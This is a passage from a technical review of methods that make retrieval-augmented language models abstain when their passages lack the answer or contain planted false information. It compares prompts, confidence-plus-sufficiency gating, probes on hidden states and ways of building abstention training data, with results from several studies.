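Questions whose passages contain false information also need their own category. Setiawan plants a wrong name in a passage and counts any answer as a failure, even a correct one. But the context can still contain enough information to answer the question, and a model that repeats the planted name is following its passages faithfully. If a developer mixes these questions with ones whose passages lack an answer, the rate at which the model answers when it should abstain will combine failures to detect missing evidence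 with failures to detect false information.

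## Getting abstention without training the answering model

The easiest thing to try after a baseline test is a prompt that tells the model to answer only from the context and to say so if the answer isn't there. This needs no training and can be used with any model. In three studies from 2026, results ranged from almost no unsupported claims to models that answered nearly every question they should have declined. Much of the difference seems to come from what the passages contained.

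### Questions the material partly covers

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered three-part questions when the reference material covered only some of the parts. For example, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough, but the material covers only the degree and the test. Five such questions, each with six versions of the material, made 30 cases, and the models answered each case five times.

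Some versions of the material can lead to a wrong inference. One states that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that their family members have the same right to health care, but not what the payment covers, so it is easy to wrongly conclude that care is free for the whole family once the surcharge is paid.

The default prompt called the model an advisory assistant and gave it the material without explaining how to use it. The stricter prompt added an instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question that the material didn't cover.

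| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% → 0% | 90% → 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | 25% → 2% | 26% → 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% → 0% | 1% → 7% |

The high starting rates therefore reflect these models' default behavior rather than the limits of their ability. The instruction did not worsen Haiku's answers on covered parts, but Llama withheld some answers it could have given.

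Most of the remaining errors made the material sound more definite than it was. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No", and a test score that most programs require became the score the student needed. Haiku had graded all the answers, including its own, and missed many of these errors. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers, the rate of unsupported additions under the stricter prompt rose to 17% for Haiku and 19% for Llama. Unsupported claims about parts the material didn't cover stayed low, at 2% and 9%. Mohammadi's labels matched Haiku's on 20 of 30 parts and Sonnet's on 22, so the rate of overstatement is uncertain. A developer could tell the model to keep qualifiers such as "most" and "may", but Mohammadi didn't test this.

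This was a pilot with short materials written by one person, and the gaps in them were easy to define.

### Missing evidence and false evidence

Setiawan's benchmark, GRAB-RAG, tests three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on the same questions with supporting, missing and false evidence. Half of the 1,000 questions come from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. To create false evidence, software replaces the answer in a supporting passage with another of the same type, which it could do cleanly for 532 questions. One question asks who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", and the edited passage names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The other four passages don't contain the correct answer, so they don't contradict the false one.

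When told to use only the context, the models answered 58.2% of the questions with false evidence. Adding a rule to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information lowered this to 41.6%. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered under that rule.

| Model | Natural Questions, missing / false | HotpotQA, missing / false |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0 / 43.1 | 0.0 / 13.6 |
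| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 / 74.3 | 0.9 / 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 / 71.3 | 0.0 / 19.4 |

When the evidence was missing, the models almost never answered, though the paper's text gives a looser upper limit of 3%. When the evidence was false, 63% of their answers repeated the planted name and 3% were correct.

According to Setiawan, this happens because the rule makes the model judge whether the context is sufficient, and a false passage can be sufficient. Sufficiency may also explain the lower rates on HotpotQA, whose questions connect facts from several passages. Changing a name in one passage often breaks the connection, which gives the model a reason to abstain.

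Telling the models to reason about whether the evidence was sufficient before deciding hardly helped. They still answered 37.8% of the questions that came with false evidence. When three of the five passages supported the answer and two were near misses, they refused 11.5% of the questions they could answer, up from 8.7% with the plain rule.

When every passage supported the answer, even the plain rule reduced the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers it turned into abstentions, 54.2% had been wrong and 45.8% correct.

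### Passages that almost answer the question

Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, then tested them on 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient contexts from six datasets. When the context was insufficient, the models still answered between 40.0% (Phi-4) and 99.3% (SmolLM2-135M) of the questions, and nine of the 12 answered more than half. The models also refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient context.

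The results probably differ from GRAB-RAG's because of how close the passages come to an answer. In its missing-evidence cases, GRAB-RAG removes every supporting passage, while many of Chen and colleagues' insufficient contexts keep some of the support. In their version of HotpotQA, for instance, they replace only one supporting passage. For the question about *Parasite*, GRAB-RAG's method would remove both the passage that names Bong Joon-ho and the one with his birth year. Chen and colleagues' method could leave the passage naming Bong, so the model would only have to fill in a date. They also use SQuAD 2.0, for which people wrote unanswerable questions to fit a passage that doesn't answer them.

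*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. It tested 27 models on features of the video game *Minecraft* that first appeared in the game's wiki after the document collection's cutoff date. Each question begins with a short scene from the familiar part of the game, so the search tends to return pages about the scene. Removing the scenes made all ten models in that comparison abstain correctly more often.

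Model size explains less. SmolLM2, with only 135 million parameters, may be too small to follow the instruction. But among the Qwen3 models Chen and colleagues tested, the rate of answering despite insufficient context did not fall steadily with size. It was 53.7% at 0.6 billion parameters, 61.3% at 8 billion and 48.7% at 32 billion. GRAB-RAG's models had at most 8 billion parameters and almost always abstained when evidence was missing. Thakur and colleagues found that larger models answered more accurately, but they found no significant link between correct abstention and a model's size or release date. Upgrading to a bigger or newer model is therefore not a dependable fix.

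The prompts and scoring differed too. GRAB-RAG has the model fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain" before it writes the answer, which may encourage it to consider the choice. Chen and colleagues asked for a single word and capped replies at 24 tokens, which left little room for a partial answer. Mohammadi graded each part of a question separately and did not penalize skipping an uncovered part, so a model could pass by answering two parts and ignoring the third. Nobody has run the same models through all three tests, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

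### When an instruction is enough

An instruction to abstain may be enough when the documents are reliable, it is obvious when they lack the answer, and an occasional unsupported answer does little harm. An example is an assistant for a company's product manuals, if most of its unanswerable questions concern products the manuals don't cover. An instruction is riskier when answers combine several facts, when documents closely resemble one another, as successive versions of a contract do, or when old pages remain in the collection. Developers can check whether an instruction is enough by testing the prompt on near-miss passages that contain only part of the evidence needed.

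The wording of an abstention also matters. Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, when the retrieved pages covered only the older kinds of armor. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item in the game and would give no protection, but the item exists and gives four points. The model had grounds to say only that the pages didn't mention it, so an instruction should tell the model not to treat a missing fact as a false one.

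A stricter prompt can also make models abstain too often. When Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt from RefusalBench that told models to answer only from the context, the models declined many answerable questions.

Letting the model decide when to search again doesn't necessarily help either. Thakur and colleagues allowed models up to two more searches when they judged their passages insufficient. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of 40 configurations (each a model with its reasoning mode on or off), while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. By contrast, a single search raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations compared with no search. This seems to conflict with Joren and colleagues' finding that passages made models abstain less, but Claude and Gemini had already declined most of those questions without passages, so they had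 little room to improve.

A model may detect that information is missing and still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports this in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A separate check can prevent such answers because the model no longer makes the final decision about whether to answer.

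### Combining a sufficiency label with confidence

Refusing every question with insufficient context would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore use both a label for whether the context is sufficient and the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain, a method they call selective generation.

1. The model gives its two most likely answers and a probability for each, and the system keeps the likelier one. For open models, Joren and colleagues instead sample 20 answers and ask the model five times whether an answer is correct.
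2. A separate rater model reads the question and the passages, without the answer, and labels the context sufficient (1) or insufficient (0).
3. A logistic regression, a simple formula for estimating probabilities, combines the two signals:

   P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·confidence + d·label))

The developer fits the weights a, b and d on questions with known answers. The system abstains if P(wrong) is above a chosen threshold and otherwise gives the answer.

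Raising the threshold increases coverage and usually lowers selective accuracy. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the developer can set the threshold based on the penalty for a wrong answer.

Joren and colleagues used FLAMe, a cheaper 24-billion-parameter model, instead of the Gemini rater. FLAMe was right on 87.8% of the 115 test contexts, compared with 93% for Gemini. Its precision and recall imply that it made 14 errors, and that in about ten of them it rated an insufficient context as sufficient. FLAMe reads long contexts in chunks of 1,600 tokens and rates the whole context sufficient if any one chunk is, so it can reject a sufficient context when the answer requires facts from two chunks.

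Despite the weaker rater, the combination often beat confidence alone. On HotpotQA, it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by more than 5 points at about 70% coverage. If the model answered 350 of 500 questions, at least 17 more of those answers would be correct. Gemma 2 27B gained more than 10 points there when it answered only the questions on which it scored best. On Musique, Gemma gained nothing, and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Joren and colleagues suggest that confidence alone could identify most of the errors because Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right.

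Selective generation does not enforce grounding, because its regression predicts whether an answer matches the answer key, not whether the passages support it. It will usually accept a confident, correct answer that the model gave from memory. A system that may answer only from its documents should abstain whenever the label is "insufficient", however confident the model is. Selective generation also accepts or rejects each answer as a whole, so it cannot remove one invented detail from an otherwise good answer.

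Confidence checks can miss unsupported answers when sources conflict, as *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) shows. The paper's check decides whether to block an answer by averaging three measures: how much the answer varies when the model is asked again, how much it changes when the question is reworded, and how few words it shares with the context. When two sources disagreed, GPT-4o tended to pick one and stick with it. Its answers were consistent and used words from the context, so the check let through seven of ten. An instruction to abstain caught all ten, but it also made the model refuse one of ten answerable questions, which the check had allowed. Using both methods caught all ten conflicts but kept the false refusal. With only ten questions of each kind, these figures are only illustrative.

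### Scoring the passages before the model answers

Selective generation needs an answer before it can decide, so the system pays for answers it then discards. Chen and colleagues' scorer, RINSE, uses only the question and the passages. It combines three signals:

- *Coverage* measures whether the passages address every part of the question. The software splits the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the best match for each. If the birth-year passage is missing, the piece containing "born" should match poorly.
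- *Answer text* measures whether any passage contains a phrase that looks like an answer. A small reading model compares its best candidate phrase with the option "no answer".
- *Joint reading* measures whether the passages are sufficient together. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the question with the five most relevant passages, and RINSE compares its hidden state with those for known sufficient and insufficient examples.

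RINSE adds them with equal weight:

s = Σ (hᵣ − cᵣ(n) − μᵣ) / σᵣ

Here hᵣ is the raw value of signal r and n is the number of passages. Raw values tend to rise as passages are added, and cᵣ(n) corrects for this. The mean μᵣ and standard deviation σᵣ put the three signals on the same scale.

Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on pairs of related examples, one sufficient and one insufficient. RINSE scored the sufficient example higher 83.7% of the time on average across six datasets, where chance is 50%. GPT-6 Luna, a frontier model given the instructions that Joren and colleagues wrote for their rater, reached 78.4%. A local 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same instructions reached only 54.0%, so a small model can't simply replace the frontier model.

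However, the comparison with GPT-6 Luna overstates RINSE's advantage. GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no labels, so it often gave both examples in a pair the same label, which counted as half a point. These ties made up 26–57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. The 57% must be for NeoQA, a dataset of invented news events, where GPT-6 Luna scored 0.676. That implies it was right on about 91% of the NeoQA pairs where its two labels differed. On pairs of real search results, RINSE scored 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.800.

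RINSE takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one data-center GPU, compared with 92 milliseconds for the fastest of the 12 answering models. The slowest 5% of questions take 603 milliseconds or more, mainly because of the model that matches passages to the question.

RINSE worked less well as a gate in front of the 12 models. On average, it reduced how often they answered with insufficient context from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced how often they answered with sufficient context from 86.1% to 78.3%. Gating is harder than ranking a pair because one threshold has to work for unrelated questions.

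Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how common insufficient contexts are. Suppose every answer from a sufficient context is correct and every answer from an insufficient one is harmful. If the two kinds of context are equally common, the gate is worthwhile when the harm from a harmful answer is more than about 0.6 times the value of a correct one. If only one context in ten is insufficient, the harm must be more than 5.6 times the value.

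RINSE does worst on SQuAD 2.0 (0.684), where the unanswerable questions use much of the passage's vocabulary. Adding 20 irrelevant passages to both sides of each pair lowered its average from 0.847 to 0.804, in a version of the test that also reordered the passages. Because its output is a single number, it doesn't show the user which fact is missing.

### Using the model's internal activations

A developer who runs an open model can use a *probe*, a simple classifier or formula that uses the model's hidden states to predict whether evidence is missing. This doesn't change the model. The circuit classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained is one example, but a probe can be much simpler.

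Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, start with the average hidden state for unanswerable questions and subtract the average for answerable ones:

v = mean(h | unanswerable) − mean(h | answerable)

They calculate v at several layers and token positions just before the model's reply. They then add each v to the hidden state and keep the one that most increases the chance that the model starts to write "unanswerable". The score for a new question is the dot product of its hidden state and v, scaled to length 1. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the question as unanswerable.

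This score was compared with a trained classifier that used the same hidden states, on four datasets and two models. On the dataset used for fitting, the classifier did slightly better, catching about 87% of unanswerable questions versus about 83% for the score. On new datasets, the classifier's rate fell by an average of 30 percentage points and the score's by only 7, probably because the classifier had learned clues specific to one dataset. Resetting the score's threshold on labeled examples from the new dataset recovered most of its loss.

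In a sample of 100 of the probe's measured errors, Lavi and colleagues found that 26 came from wrong labels in the datasets.

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) compared a similar score with asking Qwen2.5-7B directly whether its context was sufficient. Asking was right 71.3% of the time. The score was right 82.5% of the time, or 80.2% on datasets it had not been fitted on. Classifiers trained to make the same judgment lost 16 to 22 points on new datasets, which left them less accurate than asking. On SQuAD 2.0, asking and the score were both 85.6% accurate. The score's advantage came from the other datasets, especially two versions of Musique, where answers combine several facts and asking did little better than chance.

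The score takes almost no extra computation, since the model calculates its hidden states anyway. But Luo and colleagues set the threshold for a new dataset at the median score, which works only because exactly half of their test questions are unanswerable. If one in ten real questions were unanswerable, a median threshold would still reject half of all questions, and at least 40% of all questions would be answerable but refused. A developer therefore needs some labeled questions with a realistic share of unanswerable ones to set the threshold.

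An accurate probe may still be no better than a good prompt. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of probes on six newer open models. Probes fitted on SQuAD 2.0 worked fairly well on Musique, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.90. But when the researchers used probes to block answers from four of the models, the system abstained better than with no instruction and worse than with a one-line instruction to abstain. Luo and colleagues' comparison differed because they asked an older model for a separate judgment of sufficiency. A developer should therefore compare a probe with the best available prompt, not with the unmodified model.

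Probes fitted on single questions also failed in conversations where the user supplied details one turn at a time. In 74–98% of these conversations, they indicated too early that the model had enough information, typically by one or two turns. Probes fitted on conversations were far more accurate, but no better than a classifier that only counted the words in the user's messages.

Adding v to the hidden state can also force a model to abstain, but it doesn't make the model more selective. At the strongest setting Lavi and colleagues tried, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Scoring the hidden state is more useful, but it requires access to the model's activations, which commercial APIs generally don't provide.

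### Checking for false passages

None of these sufficiency checks is designed to stop a false but complete passage. Detecting the error requires information from outside the passage.

Setiawan tried using the model's own memory. The model answers once from the passages, under the rule to abstain if they are insufficient, and once without them. If it abstains the first time, so does the system. If it has no answer from memory, or gives its memory a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer from the passages. Otherwise one of two checks decides:

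- The *answer comparison* abstains unless the two answers share nearly all their words.
- The *passage comparison* uses a model trained to detect contradictions, and abstains if any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

The table compares them with the instruction alone. The last two columns give the share of questions refused among those the model can answer correctly from supporting passages.

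| Method | Answered with a false passage | Refused, all passages supporting | Refused, three of five supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 41.6% | 0% (by definition) | 8.7% |
| With answer comparison | 13.3% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| With passage comparison | 14.0% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

Both checks stop about two-thirds of the answers from false passages, but they also discard many correct answers, mainly because the models answer poorly from memory. Without passages, the models correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the false-evidence test. When a correct passage contradicts a wrong answer that the model gives confidently from memory, the system abstains, even though correcting such answers is a main purpose of retrieval. The answer comparison can also reject two correct answers because they are worded differently.

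Neither check helps if the model's memory and the passage contain the same error. The checks also do little for a model that rarely answers from memory. When given no passages, Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of HotpotQA questions. With the checks, its rate of answering from false passages fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

Whether the passage comparison is worthwhile depends on how often questions come with a false passage and how much harm wrong answers do. For a rough estimate, assume that the model answers half of all questions correctly when the passages are good, and ignore any wrong answers the check removes in those cases. The check then removes about 16 correct answers per 100 questions with good passages and prevents about 28 wrong answers per 100 questions with a false passage. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the check is worthwhile only when more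 than a third of questions have a false passage. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, about 6% is enough.

Setiawan presents the checks as diagnostic tools rather than something to deploy, and suggests instead checking whether passages agree or running a second, independent search. Either could expose an error that the model's memory can't, provided the additional sources didn't copy it from the same place.

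## Building training examples that teach when to abstain

Developers can also train the answering model itself to abstain. Whether it learns to do so depends first on its training examples. Most question-answering datasets pair each question with a passage that contains the answer, and training makes that answer more probable. These datasets have no examples where the correct response is "The passages don't say", so a model can score well by picking the phrase that looks most related to the question, without checking that the passage supports it.

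In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) gave such a model, T5-XL, passages that discussed the question and mentioned the correct answer but didn't connect the two, so the passages didn't support the answer. The model abstained 0.4% of the time. It copied the correct answer from the passage in 70.7% of cases and gave an answer that wasn't in the passage in 26.5%. When the correct answer was replaced with a wrong one of the same type, the model still copied the replacement 60.2% of the time, so most of the copying didn't depend on recognizing the right answer.

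If the training passages often lack the target answer, the model may also learn to rely less on passages, as Longpre and colleagues' results suggested.

Training data also needs examples that pair insufficient context with a target reply that admits the gap. Developers can choose how to word that reply. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a banking assistant, uses an explicit "I don't know". A developer who wants partial answers needs targets such as "The passages name Bong Joon-ho as the director but don't give his birth year", because training only on a fixed refusal gives the model no examples of partial answers.

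### Five ways to make a question unanswerable

The *Parasite* question shows how the methods differ. The original example has two passages, one naming the director and one giving his birth year.

| Method | Question | Passages | What may give the label away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | When was *Parasite*'s director born? | Two passages about volcanoes | They share almost no words with the question |
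| Near-miss passage | Same | The 2019 award and the film's plot | They may match the question less closely than real evidence does |
| Deletion | Same | The director only | There are fewer passages |
| Substitution | Same | The director and the 2019 award | The new passage may not fit with the rest |
| Changed question | Where was *Parasite*'s director born? | Both original passages | The wording of the question |

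Random passages are easy to collect and rarely contain the answer by accident. Near-miss passages are more like what a failed search returns, but they are more likely to contain the answer in different wording. Deletion and substitution can leave part of the evidence in place, which teaches the model to check every step. Changing the question leaves the passages untouched, so nothing in them can reveal the label, but somebody has to write a good question.

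### Human-written near misses

The best-known set of changed questions is SQuAD 2.0. Its predecessor had questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that always contained the answer. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to add 53,775 questions that could not be answered from the same paragraphs. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, which had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type.

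One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", which the paragraph doesn't answer. A model that looks only for the name of a law will reply "Bald Eagle Protection Act". For both models and people, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the plausible answers that the workers had identified.

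Rajpurkar and colleagues compared these human-written questions with two kinds that software can make. One pairs a question with a different paragraph from the same article, and the other edits the question by rule, swapping names and numbers or replacing words with their opposites. They trained and tested models on each kind separately, and models did much worse on the human-written questions even after training on them. The best model scored 67.6 on those, compared with 83.0 on the swapped paragraphs and 89.6 on the rule-based edits. (The score, F1, measures word overlap with the correct answer and gives full marks for a correct abstention.) Those models are very old, but the ranking helps explain later findings about training.

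Abdumalikov and colleagues tested whether easy examples prepare a model for hard ones. They trained T5-XL on answerable Google queries and on queries paired with random passages, which it was trained to label "unanswerable". They then added SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and trained the model again. For the harder tests, they used ChatGPT to write passages that either discussed the question without answering it or mentioned the answer in an unrelated story, such as one in which the actor who played King Joffrey walks through Dublin and paints. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

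| Training data | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage mentioning the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages only | 98.0 | 1.1 | 68.1 |
| With SQuAD 2.0 added | 98.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The first model had learned to detect off-topic passages, which is of little use when a search engine has already selected passages for their topic. Testing it only on random passages would have made it look nearly perfect.

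The second row is less conclusive than it looks. Adding only unanswerable questions also raised the share of abstentions in the training data. The results cover only questions the model should decline, so a model that had become too cautious would get the same scores. The test passages were also one or two sentences long and deliberately vague, so real search results may be harder.

### Clues that give the label away

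Chen and colleagues measured how easily a program can separate sufficient from insufficient examples without judging sufficiency. They scored each clue on its own, using the same measure as for RINSE: how often the sufficient example in a pair ranked higher (0.5 is chance).

On SQuAD 2.0's paragraphs, the share of a question's words that appear in the passage scored 0.993 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions when the unanswerable ones were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when they were the human-written ones. A model trained on unrelated pairs could therefore do almost perfectly on them by counting shared words. The human-written questions contain a different but weak clue in their wording, since a classifier given only the question scored 0.607.

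The number of passages often shows whether any have been deleted. On IIRC, a dataset in which each question has its own set of passages, the passage count alone scored 0.891 as a predictor of deletion. It scored only 0.563 on NeoQA, where sets range from one passage to 120, because the size of a set there is a poor indicator of whether something is missing.

Replacing a passage keeps the number of passages fixed but can leave other clues that the set was altered. Chen and colleagues replaced a supporting passage in HotpotQA with one from another question's set. The typical replacement contained 4.6% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, compared with 44.8% for the original passage. Looking only at the worst-matching passage in each set was enough to identify altered sets with a score of 0.941. When they added the same 20 passages to both the altered and original sets, that score fell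 to 0.510, but a classifier that read the passages without the question still scored 0.743. It is better to choose a replacement from high-ranking search results for the same question, as Setiawan's tests do.

These are audits of test data, but a model can learn the same shortcuts in training. Before training, a builder can run similar checks by fitting separate small classifiers to the question alone, the passages alone and the passage count. If any of these classifiers predicts the label well, the examples need work. For a set of new Wikipedia questions, Chen and colleagues ran three rounds of filtering, each time removing the 8% of question groups whose wording was most predictable. A question-only classifier still scored 0.656 afterward.

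Deleting a question's only passage leaves nothing to read. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for probes of a model's hidden states in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. They trained one probe on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with their passages and another on the same questions with the passage left blank. They then calibrated both probes on the same labeled examples, all of which had passages.

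On new articles, keeping the passages raised the AUC from 0.923 to 0.947 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.904 to 0.934 for Gemma 2 9B. Calibration could not close this gap, because moving a threshold doesn't change how the examples are ranked. The blank-passage examples were also so easy that nearly every probe did well on them, so a test set built with blank passages would have hidden the problem.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probes to block some of the models' answers. With Qwen, the probe trained on blank passages lowered the F1 score from 81.5 to 78.7, while the one trained on real passages raised it to 82.7. The probe trained on real passages let through more correct answers but also more answers to unanswerable questions, so a developer who penalizes wrong answers heavily would need a stricter threshold.

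The advantage was not universal, since blank passages sometimes worked slightly better with a simpler kind of probe. On a second dataset, RepLiQA, the question alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.982, so the gains there may have little to do with reading the passage. The experiment also did not change the answering models, so it is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

### Building a balanced set from search results

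*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method that trains models by reinforcement learning, generates examples from questions that already have marked supporting passages. It uses a five-step procedure to avoid the problems of an obvious approach, which would give half the questions only their supporting passages and the other half random ones. The first half would then contain no distractions, and the second half would be plainly off topic.

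1. **Search with several retrievers.** For each question, five methods each supply five passages. They are word matching, embeddings, embeddings followed by a second ranking model, random choice, and an "oracle" that knows the supporting passages. The mixture gives distractors of varying difficulty and keeps the model from adapting to one search engine's habits.
2. **Split each retriever's examples in half at random.** One half will be sufficient and the other insufficient. Without this step, most examples would contain the answer, and a model could earn high rewards by always answering. Each retriever gets its own random split, so the same question can appear on both sides. If the splits are independent, about 94% of questions will do so, which makes it pointless to memorize which questions to refuse.
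3. **Force the evidence to match the label.** In the sufficient half, a missing supporting passage replaces the lowest-ranked result. In the insufficient half, a distractor replaces every supporting passage that the search found. This prevents a failed search from producing an example that demands an answer the passages don't support.
4. **Keep the length and order fixed.** Every example has five passages, and those that stay keep their order. The model can't use the passage count as a clue.
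5. **Remove duplicates.** Retrievers often return the same passages for a question. Keeping one copy of each combination stops the easiest searches from dominating the data.

Zhao and colleagues tested parts of the procedure by training Qwen3-4B on different versions of the data and giving it 500 HotpotQA questions, 204 of them with insufficient evidence. The last column shows how closely the model's quoted evidence matched the marked sentences.

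| Training data | Abstained when it should | Accuracy | Evidence match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting or random passages only | 59.8% | 78.4% | 45.4 |
| One retriever | 62.3% | 78.4% | 59.7 |
| Without forced evidence | 67.2% | 82.0% | 62.6 |
| Full procedure | 66.2% | 81.2% | 70.4 |

The largest gain is in quoting evidence, presumably because a model that has never seen a distractor next to the right passage hasn't practiced choosing between them. The gains in accuracy are small. Forcing the evidence lowered accuracy slightly here, but raised it from 80.6% to 83.6% with a search model that wasn't used in training. That is a difference of 15 questions, and Zhao and colleagues could run each version only once.

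Because the procedure removes all the marked support, the model would never be trained on multi-step questions with only part of their support missing, which are harder. The *Parasite* example, for instance, would lose both the director and the birth year. A builder can fix this by removing just one supporting passage in some examples. Shuffling the passages also helps, since a supporting passage's position could become a clue if it always came last.

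### Pairing a true passage with an invented one

None of these methods teaches a model what to do when a passage is false. In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) built a dataset for that purpose from legal documents, scientific papers, news articles and technical reports. Each of its 1,653 examples contains a real passage, a false one, a file name for each, a question and an answer. GPT-4o generated the false passages and wrote the answers from the real ones alone. During training, the model receives both passages with an instruction to use only the information provided, and learns to reproduce the answer.

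In a *Parasite* version, a real film encyclopedia might give 1969 and an invented fan page 1959, and the target answer would be "1969". The model can learn something useful only if the prompt contains a reason to prefer the encyclopedia. Lee and colleagues have in mind clues such as an old date or a report from a company with a similar name. Without such a clue, the model may instead learn to spot GPT-4o's writing style, which would not help with an outdated page written by a person. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 77% to 98%, but the test examples were made in the same way, so the result doesn't rule out this shortcut. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that invented passages may differ from real retrieval errors.

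Every example also has an answer, and exactly one of its two passages is true, so the dataset teaches the model to choose between passages but never to abstain. A builder could delete the true passage from some examples and make abstention the target, but only where something shows that the remaining passage doesn't apply, such as a 2021 date on a report supplied for a question about 2024. Otherwise, the false passage looks like sufficient context, and the new target would teach the model to reject good passages at random.

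*Sieve and Sage* (2026) describes making false test documents by replacing the answer in a sentence or negating the statement, then expanding the altered sentence into a document of the usual length for the collection. Matching the usual length would also be a suitable precaution for training data.

### Wrong labels

An example labeled insufficient is mislabeled if the answer is still in the context, and it teaches the model to refuse a question it could have answered. Even careful human writers make this mistake. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and found that 7 were answerable.

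Automatic removal can miss more of the evidence. GRACE, for example, removes only passages that match the marked ones. A common safeguard is to search the remaining text for the answer. Musique picked one step of each question and required its answer to be absent from all the passages, and Chen and colleagues discarded training examples of insufficient context if the answer string remained. When Setiawan replaces an answer with a false one, he changes every mention and alias so that the old answer doesn't remain in the text.

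String matching misses answers that are worded differently or must be inferred. Suppose the answer is Bong's birth year, 1969. Even if "1969" appears nowhere, the context is sufficient if one passage says that Bong turned 50 in the year *Parasite* won its award and another dates the award to 2019. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also filters some of its data by discarding any passage that a ranking model scores above the known supporting passage. This can catch a paraphrase, but not an answer that requires combining two passages.

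Strict filters also throw out passages that mention the answer in another context, which are valuable training examples. Abdumalikov and colleagues' first model answered about a third of the questions paired with such passages. A model that never sees them in training may learn to treat the presence of a familiar answer as proof that the passage supports it.

A second model can also check each example. For *InSight-doc* (2026), GPT-5-nano made small changes to answerable questions about long documents, and a verifier then rejected those that were still answerable, ambiguous or badly formed. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a panel of language models judged documents without knowing whether the example called for an answer or a refusal. They marked 39.3% of the documents in answerable examples as supporting an answer, but only 3.6% of those in refusal examples. That 3.6% is 23 documents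 spread over 128 examples, so up to 18% of the refusal examples may contain some apparent support, and human reviewers should start with those.

Correct answers can also be a sign that questions were wrongly labeled unanswerable. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) reports results on questions whose supporting passages had been removed from the collection. Subtracting the refusals and wrong answers leaves about one question in ten that the systems answered correctly. Some of these answers must have come from memory or luck, but others may have relied on evidence that the removal missed.

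The opposite error is an "answerable" example whose passage doesn't contain the answer. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators found that 9% of the yes-or-no questions from one dataset and 13% from another were unanswerable, although all were labeled "yes" or "no". One question asks whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but its passage never mentions Australia. If the label is "no", the example teaches the model to treat a missing fact as a false one, which is the mistake GPT-4 made with blank fields in restaurant data.

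Real users' questions that annotators couldn't answer are all labeled unanswerable, but for several different reasons. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 of these questions and found failed searches, false premises, unclear questions and invalid answers. Each problem calls for a different reply, so dataset builders should sort the questions by problem before writing the target replies.

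### How many abstention examples to include

Developers have used very different shares of unanswerable questions in training data. A third of SQuAD 2.0's training questions are unanswerable, and GRACE's procedure aims for half. Katerenchuk and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 30% in two-point steps. They report that 22% worked best, and that above 26% the model refused many more questions it could have answered.

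The 22% figure is the number of abstention examples relative to the rest of the data. The 17,795 abstention examples make up 18% of the full set of 98,648. The researchers also trained in two stages and seem to have put all the abstention examples in the second, where they made up 46% of the data. If so, the model finished training on a mix close to GRACE's, which is quite different from training in a single stage with 22% abstention examples.

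A simple calculation shows why no one share suits every system. If s is the share of insufficient examples in training, a model that learns the data well will judge a new context by

odds of insufficiency = L × s / (1 − s)

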